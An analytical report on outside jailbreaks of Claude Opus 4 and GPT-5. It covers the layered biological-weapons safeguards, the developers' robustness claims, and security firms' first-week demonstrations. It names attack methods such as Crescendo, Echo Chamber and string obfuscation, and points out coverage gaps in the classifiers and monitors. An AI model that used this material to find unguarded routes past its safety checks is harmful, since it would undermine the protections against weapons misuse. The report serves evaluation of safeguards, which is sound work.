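# Independent jailbreaks of AI models with biological-weapons safeguards, 2025–2026, and what they disproved

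## The safeguarded models of 2025 and how their protections worked

Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series answer questions on almost any subject, including biology. Both companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have long known how to get around that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. In 2025 both companies decided they had to prepare for models that could help an amateur towards a biological weapon, and they added further layers of protection to their newest models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Outside testers announced jailbreaks of each within hours or days. How much those announcements proved depends on which layers the testers got past and what they asked about.

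### Why these models had extra protection

Anthropic's internal Responsible Scaling Policy sorts its precautions into AI Safety Levels. Before May 2025, every Claude model ran under level 2, the baseline. Level 3 (ASL-3) becomes mandatory once a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard for Claude Opus 4, though it did not claim that the model had reached that threshold. It applied the protections as a precaution and kept the option of dropping them later.

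Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 includes trial results that help explain the hesitation. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, while people who also had a version of Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70%. The 63% average was below that, but its margin of error was 13 points either way, so the true figure could have been above the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 1.7 times the internet-only average, and Anthropic left it at level 2. Every participant made critical errors, including those with Opus 4.

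OpenAI's equivalent rulebook is its Preparedness Framework. Under it, a model has High capability in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI commits not to release such a model without extra safeguards. OpenAI first applied the label in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks by itself, and then to GPT-5 three weeks later. In both cases, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but chose to assume that it did. GPT-5 consists of several models and a router that chooses between them. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the High label to gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model, but not to gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions.

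The two companies also expected a would-be attacker to need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so they worried most about jailbreaks that keep working and much less about a single leaked fact. Anthropic acknowledged that this was an assumption, and that a novice might instead get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. It thought this less likely, but wrote that it had no confident view.

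### The vocabulary of jailbreak testing

A bakery might put a chatbot on its website and instruct it to talk about bread but never give away a recipe. If a customer words a question so that the chatbot gives out the rye recipe anyway, the customer has found a jailbreak. If the same wording also gets most of the other recipes when the customer changes only the name of the loaf, it is a *universal jailbreak*.

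Testers define "most" differently when deciding whether a jailbreak is universal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's test of an early defence, in which invited jailbreakers had to use one method to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A public challenge that February required answers to all eight of its questions. Anthropic's later definition requires answers to only a majority of questions in a domain. It also requires a *highly effective* universal jailbreak to leave most of the model's ability intact, so a method that extracts every recipe with the quantities garbled would not qualify.

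The owner might ask some friends to spend a weekend trying to get recipes out before the site opens. This is *red-teaming*, attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. She could also offer a *bug bounty*, a standing reward for strangers who get recipes out and report it to her.

Suppose the friends try one trick on fifty recipes and get five. The *attack success rate* is 10%. Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They succeeded 86% of the time against the model without the new defence and 4.4% with it. The number of attempts matters here too. OpenAI reported a rate of 0.98% for a GPT-5 campaign on the platform of the security company Gray Swan, which was 277 successful reports out of 28,367 attempts. A patient attacker needs only one of those 277, provided it keeps working and nothing else stops him.

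*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other tools. If home bakers with the leaked recipes make no better bread than home bakers with a cookbook, the leak gave them no uplift. The two-and-a-half-fold difference in Anthropic's planning trial measures uplift.

### One request, layer by layer

Now take someone with no laboratory training who asks one of these models for step-by-step help with growing a dangerous virus.

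A model's refusal training should stop it from answering dangerous requests. This is the broadest layer of protection because it covers every subject on which the developer has a policy, from hate speech and self-harm to weapons. GPT-5 uses a variant that OpenAI calls safe completion, which aims for the most helpful answer that is still safe. For a borderline biology question, that means a general explanation without the working steps. Older models instead guessed at the user's intent and then either answered or refused. OpenAI tested safe completion on hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates. GPT-5's reasoning model gave an acceptable answer 92.1% of the time, against 82.9% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI relies on its other layers to catch the rest. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that widely known universal jailbreaks already get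 round refusal training on most current models.

A classifier guard is a separate model that reads the conversation in real time and blocks a narrow class of harmful content, regardless of how the main model would respond. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which allowed recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated many example questions and answers of each kind, in several languages and in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained the guards on these. One guard reads the input and can end the exchange there if the user plainly asks for forbidden content.

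The output guard checks the answer, so it can still catch a harmful one when the question looks innocent. A jailbreaker therefore has to get a question past the input guard, get the main model to answer it, and get an answer past the output guard that is still clear enough to use.

These safeguards are narrow by design. At launch, Anthropic's covered only biological weapons, and they were narrow even within biology. In tests before release, they blocked every question from an internal trial about planning an attack, but only 64.6% of the questions in WMDP and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test, two published question sets on hazardous science. Anthropic had not expected 100%, because both sets exclude the most dangerous material.

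OpenAI screens text in two steps. A small, fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then assigns the flagged text to one of a list of categories. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, compares the list to a traffic light, with direct requests for weapons help at red. The system checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI described it most fully in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and carried it over to GPT-5.

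OpenAI's fast classifier caught 96% of biology text. On a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to catch more of the dangerous material.

If a user gets past these safeguards, monitoring can still detect the conversation afterward, though it can't stop an answer that has already been sent. Anthropic planned to run stronger classifiers over stored traffic, where speed doesn't matter. By February 2026 it had given this monitoring less priority because it had not found the results "actionable enough to prioritize". OpenAI relies on monitoring more. It scans conversations with automated systems, passes suspicious ones to human reviewers with expertise in biological threats, and bans the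 accounts, with further checks for people who return under another name. In extreme cases it may notify the police. OpenAI once tested this process on two days of its own red-teamers' traffic, and the reviewers banned every red-teamer who had been active.

Banning an individual is harder when they use a model through another company's app, because one developer's account can serve thousands of people. For GPT-5, OpenAI added a field where developers can give each end user an identifier, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the whole app. Anthropic did not list bans among its ASL-3 measures, although it enforces its usage policy as part of its baseline.

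Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to exempt vetted users from the classifier guards, because vaccine researchers and biodefence laboratories have legitimate reasons to ask questions the guards block. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, that its product for US government staff with security clearances did not require the guards, and that a few hundred other users were exempt. OpenAI's programme, as described, is less permissive. Approved users get detailed answers on dual-use biology, meaning work with both peaceful and harmful applications, but requests for weapons help stay blocked.

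### Why the subject of the question matters

The public demonstrations against GPT-5 in its first days mostly concerned Molotov cocktails, which SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* describes as a common test to prove a jailbreak. When the model answers such a request, its refusal training has failed, but its biology safeguards have all worked as designed. OpenAI's fast classifier checks only whether text concerns biology, so it doesn't pass an answer about petrol bombs to the reasoning monitor, and the answer reaches the user.

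A second gap was that OpenAI did not name "gpt-5-chat" among the models whose traffic it said its biology monitors cover. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm NeuralTrust ran its trials on that model.

A petrol-bomb test does not test the biology guards, which might still have failed. It gives some information about biology, because refusal training is the first obstacle there too, but OpenAI trained its models separately on a detailed list of biological risks, and a jailbreak that works on one subject may not work on the other. To show that a biology guard has failed, a tester has to ask a biology question of a model that has the guard and get a substantive answer.

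### The outside testers

Security firms produced most of the early GPT-5 headlines. They had roughly the same access as any paying customer, so they could use the public model but couldn't see the safeguards behind it. They also had products to sell. Tenable (2025) ended its account of jailbreaking GPT-5 by recommending its own product for controlling AI use inside companies. This commercial interest doesn't make the finding false, but it gives firms a reason to publish early and to use an example that any reader will recognise as dangerous, neither of which has much to do with testing a biology classifier.

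Hobbyists and independent jailbreakers use the same public access, mostly for reputation and sometimes for prizes. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 drew 13,960 users, of whom 339 got past at least one question. Anthropic paid the four who cleared all eight and published their names. Participants in its continuing bounty program get a monitored account and a fixed set of biology questions, but must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The public record is therefore probably skewed, because the tests most relevant to biological weapons are the least likely to appear on social media.

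Research non-profits have mixed incentives. FAR.AI, which studies the robustness of AI systems, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent before its release and 80 hours on GPT-5, and OpenAI summarised the results in its system cards. A striking result brings such a group attention and perhaps funding, but its continued early access depends on the developer's goodwill.

Government institutes get the most access to the safeguards, mainly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British team had unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful-only" versions of the models with guardrails removed, the written policy on biological misuse and the monitors' reasoning. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the team. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration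 with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic described giving both institutes similar access, plus live scores from its classifiers. With that much help, testers find weaknesses that an ordinary attacker might never reach, so a break by UK AISI shows that a weakness exists but is less useful for judging how hard it would be for an ordinary attacker to find.

The institutes also gain from publicity, since visible results help justify a public body's existence. But the companies grant access voluntarily, and in September 2025 they were the ones who published the details. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short note that refers readers to the two companies' posts.

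Testers also differ in skill. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI observed that most expert red-teamers cannot judge whether a biology answer is dangerous, and that most biologists have little experience of attacking models, so it paired the two for its most demanding tests. A firm or hobbyist working alone usually has only one kind of expertise, which may be another reason why so many demonstrations produce instructions for a petrol bomb rather than a biological weapon.

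### Releases and announcements

- 3–10 February 2025: Anthropic runs its public challenge on prototype classifiers, with questions about chemical weapons. Four participants clear all eight questions, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic accepts as universal.
- 22 May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and announces its ASL-3 protections, as reported by Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Outside testers announce jailbreaks within days.
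- 17 July 2025: OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent, its first product with the High label in biology.
- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.
- 8 August 2025: NeuralTrust and another security firm, SPLX, announce jailbreaks of GPT-5, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). Tenable, which publishes on 11 August, also puts its success within 24 hours of the release.
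- 12 September 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic publish their accounts of testing by CAISI and UK AISI, including universal jailbreaks that the government teams found.
- February 2026: Anthropic's risk report lists Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3.
- 5 March 2026: OpenAI publishes its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and describes the model's safeguards as similar to those of earlier models in the series, with new ones for cybersecurity.

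## What the developers claimed and what would count as failure

Neither company claimed that its model was impossible to jailbreak. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks, and OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that someone might find an unknown universal jailbreak after release. So a successful jailbreak contradicts a company only if it bears on one of the narrower claims that the company did make. Anthropic's claims are easier to test because it put numbers on two of them.

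### Anthropic's six claims

Anthropic set out its case in May 2025 in a short announcement and two longer reports, one on the ASL-3 protections as a whole and one on the safeguards against misuse. Its claims run from a broad standard to an exact forecast:

- (a) Its safeguards "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for CBRN weapons.
- (b) To meet that standard, it had to identify the likeliest paths to such a weapon and put significant obstacles on them.
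- (c) Finding a universal jailbreak takes skilled people a long time.
- (d) Most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, often much worse.
- (e) Anthropic can often fix a jailbreak in 1–10 days.
- (f) Universal jailbreaks that are both highly effective and publicly known will usually be on offer only "1 day out of 5–10, or less".

Claim (a) is the standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and (b) is the company's interpretation of it. The other four claims are the company's reasons for thinking it had met the standard.

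Anthropic considered two stricter readings of "robust". One would have required it to guard every path to harm, including very unlikely ones, and the other would have required its safeguards to work every time on the paths it did guard. It rejected both, partly because the policy also requires monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if defences were expected never to fail. It also argued that nobody has the real-world statistics to calculate the risk of an AI-assisted attack, so it settled for a mostly qualitative test. The test covers only the harm that AI adds to what an attacker could have done with the tools of 2023.

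Anthropic judged whether its defences were a "significant" obstacle by comparing them with the situation when it wrote the policy. Universal jailbreaks were then "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use", so almost any defence that makes a jailbreaker work hard counts as significant. The comparison describes progress fairly but makes the standard easy to meet. Anthropic also wrote the standard, interpreted it and decided that it had met it.

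The policy's red-teaming criterion is firmer. It requires evidence that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. A tester who repeatedly got detailed biological-weapons help using an ordinary account would have good evidence against (a), even on Anthropic's reading. The criterion applies whether or not the method is public.

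### How hard universal jailbreaks are to find

The main evidence for claim (c) is the public challenge of February 2025, in which participants tried to get past prototype guards on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Even participants who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader that scored their attempts.

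These figures are weaker evidence about universal jailbreaks than they look. In its account of the challenge, Anthropic judged that only one of the four participants had found a universal method. It considered another participant's method borderline, because they had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question, and ruled that the other two did not qualify. So the 50-hour average mostly measures how long it takes to get eight answers by any means.

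The average also leaves out everyone who gave up. Anthropic put the total effort at about 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours for each of the 339 participants, a third of the minimum for the four who finished. Another week might have been enough for some of the rest, though others might never have finished.

The safeguards held for five of the challenge's seven days, even though the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the safeguards unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have patched them as attacks came in.

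The challenge is the best evidence for (c), but Anthropic itself listed other differences that make the result harder to apply to Claude Opus 4. The challenge used an earlier version of the guards. The guards Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. Some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, and a real attacker's questions might be among the easier ones. Jailbreakers also had little practice against guarded models at the time and would probably improve. Finally, the challenge was about chemical weapons, while the guards on Opus 4 covered only biological ones at launch.

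Anthropic tried to close this gap with automated tests. It applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, which made about 10,000 test prompts, and the new guards blocked 99.7% of them. It also replayed attacks from an earlier bounty that had drawn out at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The new guards stopped 98.3% of these, against 93.1% for an older system that had survived thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. The new guards were thus at least as good as the older system against known attacks, but these tests didn't measure how long someone would need to invent a new one, which is the subject of (c).

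The software developer Simon Willison objected to how Anthropic defined success in the earlier, invitation-only test, which counted only a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. He argued that one that worked on some of them would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic would answer that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks, so a jailbreak that works only twice is not much use. But the public challenge partly supports Willison. Two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that Anthropic did not count as universal, which suggests that an attacker with several partial jailbreaks may not need a universal one.

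Claim (c) would be in serious doubt if people with ordinary skills began finding universal biology jailbreaks in an afternoon. One quick find by an exceptional jailbreaker would weaken it somewhat, but Anthropic did not specify how few hours would disprove it. The company's later evidence is consistent with the results of the challenge. In early 2026 Anthropic reported more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against a redesigned version of the guards, in which no attack drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an undefended model.

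### Degraded answers and quick repairs

Anthropic's wording of claim (d) varied. In the safeguards report, it wrote that "most jailbreaks appear to degrade capabilities", but in the companion report published the same month, it wrote that "some" do so significantly. By February 2026 it was using "many" and added that it was relying on limited testing. A single jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact would not refute any of these versions. The evidence in May 2025 came from graded answers and one small trial, and Anthropic warned against extending the trial's result to all jailbreaks.

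For claim (e), Anthropic ran an experiment on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming. It split them by date and treated the earlier half as attacks it had already seen. A language model wrote many variations on those attacks, and Anthropic trained a new guard on the variations. It then tested the guard on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new guard took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one or two hours, although Anthropic noted that deploying a guard could add days.

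The drawback was that the guard mistakenly blocked 21.5% of one set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought that more training on harmless biology would probably bring the rate back down.

The experiment shows that retraining works well against later attacks from the same red-teaming programme, many of which presumably resembled the earlier ones. It is less reassuring about new kinds of attack. Anthropic acknowledged that retraining helps less when an attack is unlike those in the training data, and in that report it gave a repair target of "days to weeks". It estimated weeks to months for flaws that require a redesign. The experiment also starts when Anthropic already has the jailbreak, and an attacker benefits from every day before that.

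Because Anthropic wrote only that it can "often" repair jailbreaks this fast, one slow repair wouldn't refute (e). A run of them would.

### How much failure the forecast allows

The forecast in claim (f) is roughly the number of jailbreaks that become public in a year multiplied by the days each stays usable, so it depends on the earlier claims. Few jailbreaks become public if they are hard to find, and each works for only a few days if repairs are quick. Claim (d) affects which jailbreaks count, because one that badly degrades the model is not "highly effective".

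One day in ten is 37 days a year, and one day in five is 73. Because Anthropic wrote "or less", the forecast clearly fails only above 73 days. If four such jailbreaks became public at different times in a year and Anthropic fixed each in 10 days, attackers would have a working method for 40 days, or 11% of the year, which is within the forecast. If each fix took 30 days, they would have one for 120 days, or 33% of the year, and the forecast would fail.

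| Public jailbreaks in a year | Days each stays usable | Days with one available | Share of the year | Within the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 11% | Yes |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 19% | Yes |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 22% | No |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 16% | Yes |
| 4 | 30 | 120 | 33% | No |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 25% | No |

These sums assume that no two jailbreaks are available at the same time; any overlap would lower the total. They also assume that the forecast covers a year, since Anthropic did not name a period. A jailbreak that lasts 10 days takes up a third of a month but less than 3% of a year, so the choice of period strongly affects how early the forecast could be judged to have failed.

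The allowance is generous for a safeguard against biological weapons. Anthropic could be right about (f) even if, for ten weeks of the year, anyone could find a highly effective universal jailbreak by searching the internet. Anthropic argues that a weapons project takes weeks or months, so an attacker who loses access after ten days has to stop or wait for the next jailbreak. This is plausible if the attacker needs help throughout, but the argument fails if they can get a full plan in one sitting. Anthropic had no confident view on whether they could.

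Anthropic claimed that working jailbreaks would be "rarely available", not that nobody could break the model. A single jailbreak can't refute that claim, because it shows only that the model could be broken while that jailbreak worked. To test the claim, someone would have to track how often working jailbreaks were available over a long period.

Many jailbreaks add no days to the count, because Anthropic defines "publicly known" as easy to find by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". If a red-teamer reports a method only to Anthropic, under a non-disclosure agreement, it adds none, however well it works and however long the repair takes. Nor does a method count if the tester posts a screenshot of a harmful answer but withholds the prompt. Testers who disclose responsibly therefore can't refute (f), because that would require publishing a method that keeps working for long enough.

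Private jailbreaks are still evidence on (c) and (d), and they bear on two other judgments in the safeguards report. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a private universal jailbreak alone, because he would have to find it well before the bounty hunters and other testers did. It also thought it unlikely that he would buy one, because the seller's other customers would all have to keep it from Anthropic despite a reward of up to $26,000 for reporting it. If several testers independently found the same unpatched method, that would suggest an attacker could find it too.

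Outsiders would struggle to count the days for (f) themselves. They can collect public posts, but they would have to ask the model dangerous questions to learn whether a method still works and leaves the model capable. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that it is often unclear whether a slightly degraded jailbreak still qualifies as highly effective. It planned to watch for public jailbreaks through its bounty and through threat-intelligence firms it hired, and to review its whole argument at least once a year, but it did not promise to publish the number of days.

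The developer also did not say it would withdraw a model if the forecast failed. It wrote that it would very likely notice the failure and could then consider "costly remediations", such as larger classifiers or extra layers of defence, but it did not commit to any of them. Its firmest commitment was that if it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the executive in charge of the policy would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

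### What Anthropic excluded

Anthropic wrote in the announcement that its ASL-3 measures do not aim to address problems unrelated to CBRN weapons, defend against non-universal jailbreaks, or withhold commonly available single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. In the safeguards report, it also left short interactions out of its main analysis. It thought the safeguards would still reduce the risk from these interactions but was less sure by how much.

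The narrowest limit is in a footnote to the companion report, where Anthropic wrote that the guards were initially "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. Elsewhere in the same documents it referred to CBRN weapons in general, so a reader who missed the footnote could reasonably conclude that the guards also covered nerve agents. In February 2026 Anthropic explained that it had put biology first because it thought a single pathogen could cause a pandemic, whereas an attacker using chemical weapons would need many separate attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to catch him.

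A tester who gets Opus 4 to explain how to make a chemical weapon can fairly point out that claim (a), as worded, covers chemical weapons, but the new safeguards did not. However, like the petrol-bomb tests of GPT-5, this result is not evidence about the biology safeguards, and it adds no days to the count for (f).

Anthropic published these limits on the day it released the model, so it did not add them later to explain away a jailbreak. Meeting them is still hard, because a tester has to show that the jailbreak works on most biology questions and leaves the model capable. For (f), the jailbreak also has to be public.

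### OpenAI's standard

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published the version of its *Preparedness Framework* that applied to GPT-5. Under this framework, a model counts as High in biology only if it helps a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 would. OpenAI aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

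Before OpenAI releases a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, the company promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the resulting standard "super vague" because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right requirement for any dangerous capability at any level.

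The criticism is fair as far as the published standard goes. OpenAI commits to choosing a measure and a threshold for each safeguard, and it gives examples of useful measures, such as how long it takes to patch a new jailbreak. But in the GPT-5 system card it published test results without the thresholds. It reported how much dangerous material the reasoning monitor caught in a hard test set, but not how low that figure would have had to be to stop the release. The thresholds may be in OpenAI's internal safeguards report, which the card summarizes.

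OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

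OpenAI's threat model is close to Anthropic's. Its fullest account is in the *ChatGPT agent* system card, which the GPT-5 card cites. OpenAI worked with outside experts to map the stages of a biological attack and identify the critical steps, where AI could help most and where failure would set attackers back a long time or make them give up. Based on this mapping, OpenAI expects attackers to spend weeks or months probing, so it focuses on universal jailbreaks.

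OpenAI also planned for a second kind of attacker, an expert who uses the model to create or modify a known threat. The assumption of long, persistent probing seems more likely to hold for novices than for experts, who might need only a few answers and could tell which were wrong.

As with Anthropic, OpenAI's label covers more than its safeguards do. OpenAI treats GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry together, but the monitors it describes screen for biology. It did not list chemical weapons as an exclusion, so readers have to infer the gap from the design.

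### Whether a jailbreak could refute OpenAI

The strongest claim in the GPT-5 card is about what OpenAI calls robustness: with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". The claim is absolute, so a single counterexample would refute it, but that counterexample would have to be severe harm, or at least proof that a user could cause it. Getting a complete set of dangerous instructions through a jailbreak does not itself hurt anyone, and OpenAI could reply that it would have banned a real attacker long before he finished.

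OpenAI's framework includes a version that would be easier to refute. As an example of what a developer might claim, OpenAI wrote that users cannot cause the harm "because they cannot elicit the capability", since the model resists jailbreaks. One universal jailbreak that recovered the model's full biological ability would contradict that. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI kept the conclusion but left out this reason.

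Later in the same card, OpenAI accepts that someone may discover a universal jailbreak after release. It considers that risk sufficiently minimized, mainly because such jailbreaks will be hard to discover, people who seek dangerous biology content may lose their accounts, and OpenAI expects to find and respond to public jailbreaks through its bug bounty and repair programme. The wording is almost the same as for ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier.

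OpenAI gave no numbers for any of these reasons, such as how many hours a universal jailbreak would take to find or how often one would be available. It described a process for patching "all universal jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities" that people discover in ChatGPT agent but set no deadline for the repairs. It also did not say what result would show that the safeguards were insufficient. The closest it came was a promise in the framework to review them if it found reasonable evidence that they were "not working as expected", but it did not define what it expected.

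Testers can still check each of the three reasons. The first would look wrong if ordinary users found universal biology jailbreaks within hours. It would count against the second if a tester spent weeks extracting weapons-related answers from one account and OpenAI never acted. The third would fail if a public jailbreak kept working for months. But without numerical thresholds, OpenAI and its critics could disagree about whether the same result was bad enough to count as failure.

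### A claim with a defined threshold

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4, describes how a developer could define failure in advance. Its authors, some of whom work at UK AISI, imagine a company that chooses a maximum acceptable level of expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year. Experts write a representative set of dangerous requests, and red-teamers try to get them answered. The company records how many requests each tester gets answered per hour of effort. If it would have banned a tester's account, it adds the time an attacker would need to get a new one.

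The company then turns those hours into an estimate of risk. It estimates how long novices would be willing to spend on an attack and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, with and without the model. If getting past the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save, most would-be attackers gain nothing from using the model. The company keeps testing after release and has to fix the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate reaches the limit. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, which they call an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need.

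The method depends on guesses about how determined and competent terrorists are, so Anthropic's objection that nobody has solid statistics on this fully applies. An exact limit is of little use if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. But the guesses would be written down for others to dispute, and private jailbreaks would count. If a red-teamer found a universal jailbreak in two hours and told only the company, Anthropic's count for (f) would stay at zero, but the estimated risk under Clymer and colleagues' method would rise.

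## The first-week demonstrations against GPT-5

Three security firms announced jailbreaks of GPT-5 within about a day of its release on 7 August 2025. NeuralTrust and Tenable got the model to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, and SPLX published an exchange in which it agreed to explain how to build a bomb. None of the three reported asking about biology. The demonstrations showed that GPT-5's refusal training failed on incendiaries and explosives, but they did not test its biology monitors.

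### What the firms did

NeuralTrust published the least. *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) describes a manual test of the two methods in its title on the model gpt-5-chat, using one request, for Molotov cocktail instructions. The only result is a table row that reads "Successful instance observed". Jordà doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown, and he doesn't explain how NeuralTrust judged the answer. He responsibly removed the instructions from the post, but this means readers can't check how detailed they were.

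A month earlier, NeuralTrust had reported success rates against Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, of 67% for Molotov cocktails, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for toxins, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*. But it published no toxin result for GPT-5. NeuralTrust sells a gateway that screens conversations with AI models and a tool for red-teaming them. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) promotes both by name, and Jordà's post ends by recommending the same two kinds of product.

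Tenable showed screenshots of a single conversation in which it got a step-by-step recipe for a Molotov cocktail after four questions, using a version of a known method called Crescendo. The firm counted the recipe itself as success and did not report any other attempts. It called the Molotov cocktail an explosive, though it is an incendiary weapon. Tenable referred to its target only as GPT-5 or "ChatGPT-5", so it is unclear whether the fast model or the reasoning model answered.

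SPLX ran by far the largest test. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reports more than 1,000 attack scenarios in each of three set-ups, which differed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The first set-up had no system prompt, the second had a short, generic safety prompt, and the third had a "hardened" prompt written with SPLX's own product. SPLX ran the same tests on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and scored both out of 100:

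| System prompt | Model | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| None | GPT-4o | 29 | 82 | 20 | 0 |
| Basic | GPT-5 | 57 | 43 | 57 | 43 |
| Basic | GPT-4o | 81 | 52 | 95 | 72 |
| Hardened | GPT-5 | 55 | 55 | 52 | 67 |
| Hardened | GPT-4o | 97 | 94 | 98 | 99 |

"Security" includes attempts to get sensitive data as well as jailbreaks, and "safety" covers harmful content and misuse. "Business alignment" measures whether a company's chatbot refuses tasks outside its job, keeps information private and avoids promoting competitors, which has little to do with weapons. A model with no system prompt has no description of its job, which may be why even GPT-4o scored zero.

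The scores are hard to interpret. SPLX does not publish its scenarios, the number in each category or the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded, and it does not say which GPT-5 model it tested. The overall score isn't a simple average of the category scores. With the hardened prompt, GPT-5's four category scores average 69, including a 100 for trustworthiness that the table above leaves out, but SPLX gives an overall score of 55.

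Some of the results are also odd. GPT-4o's security score fell from 82 to 52 when SPLX added the basic safety prompt, and GPT-5's safety score fell from 57 to 52 when SPLX replaced the basic prompt with its hardened one. Yet the firm concluded that its hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels". SPLX sells prompt hardening, automated red-teaming and filters that run while a model is in use, and the post ends by offering a free scan.

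SPLX used the bomb question to illustrate one method, which it calls a StringJoin Obfuscation Attack. SecurityWeek quoted the start of the model's reply, a statement that it would explain "exactly how". This shows that the model did not refuse, but not that the instructions were any good, and SPLX did not report having an expert check them.

### Why these were not biology tests

SPLX's thousand scenarios may have included some biology, but its post lists no biology category or results. NeuralTrust and Tenable both reported on the same single subject.

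The model NeuralTrust used was probably also the wrong one for testing OpenAI's biology monitors. When OpenAI released GPT-5 to developers, it said "gpt-5-chat-latest" was the non-reasoning model from ChatGPT, and the biology monitors it described cover only reasoning models. If NeuralTrust had asked gpt-5-chat how to grow a virus, there would probably have been no monitor to get past. A harmful answer would have shown a gap in the monitors' coverage, but not that they fail where OpenAI uses them.

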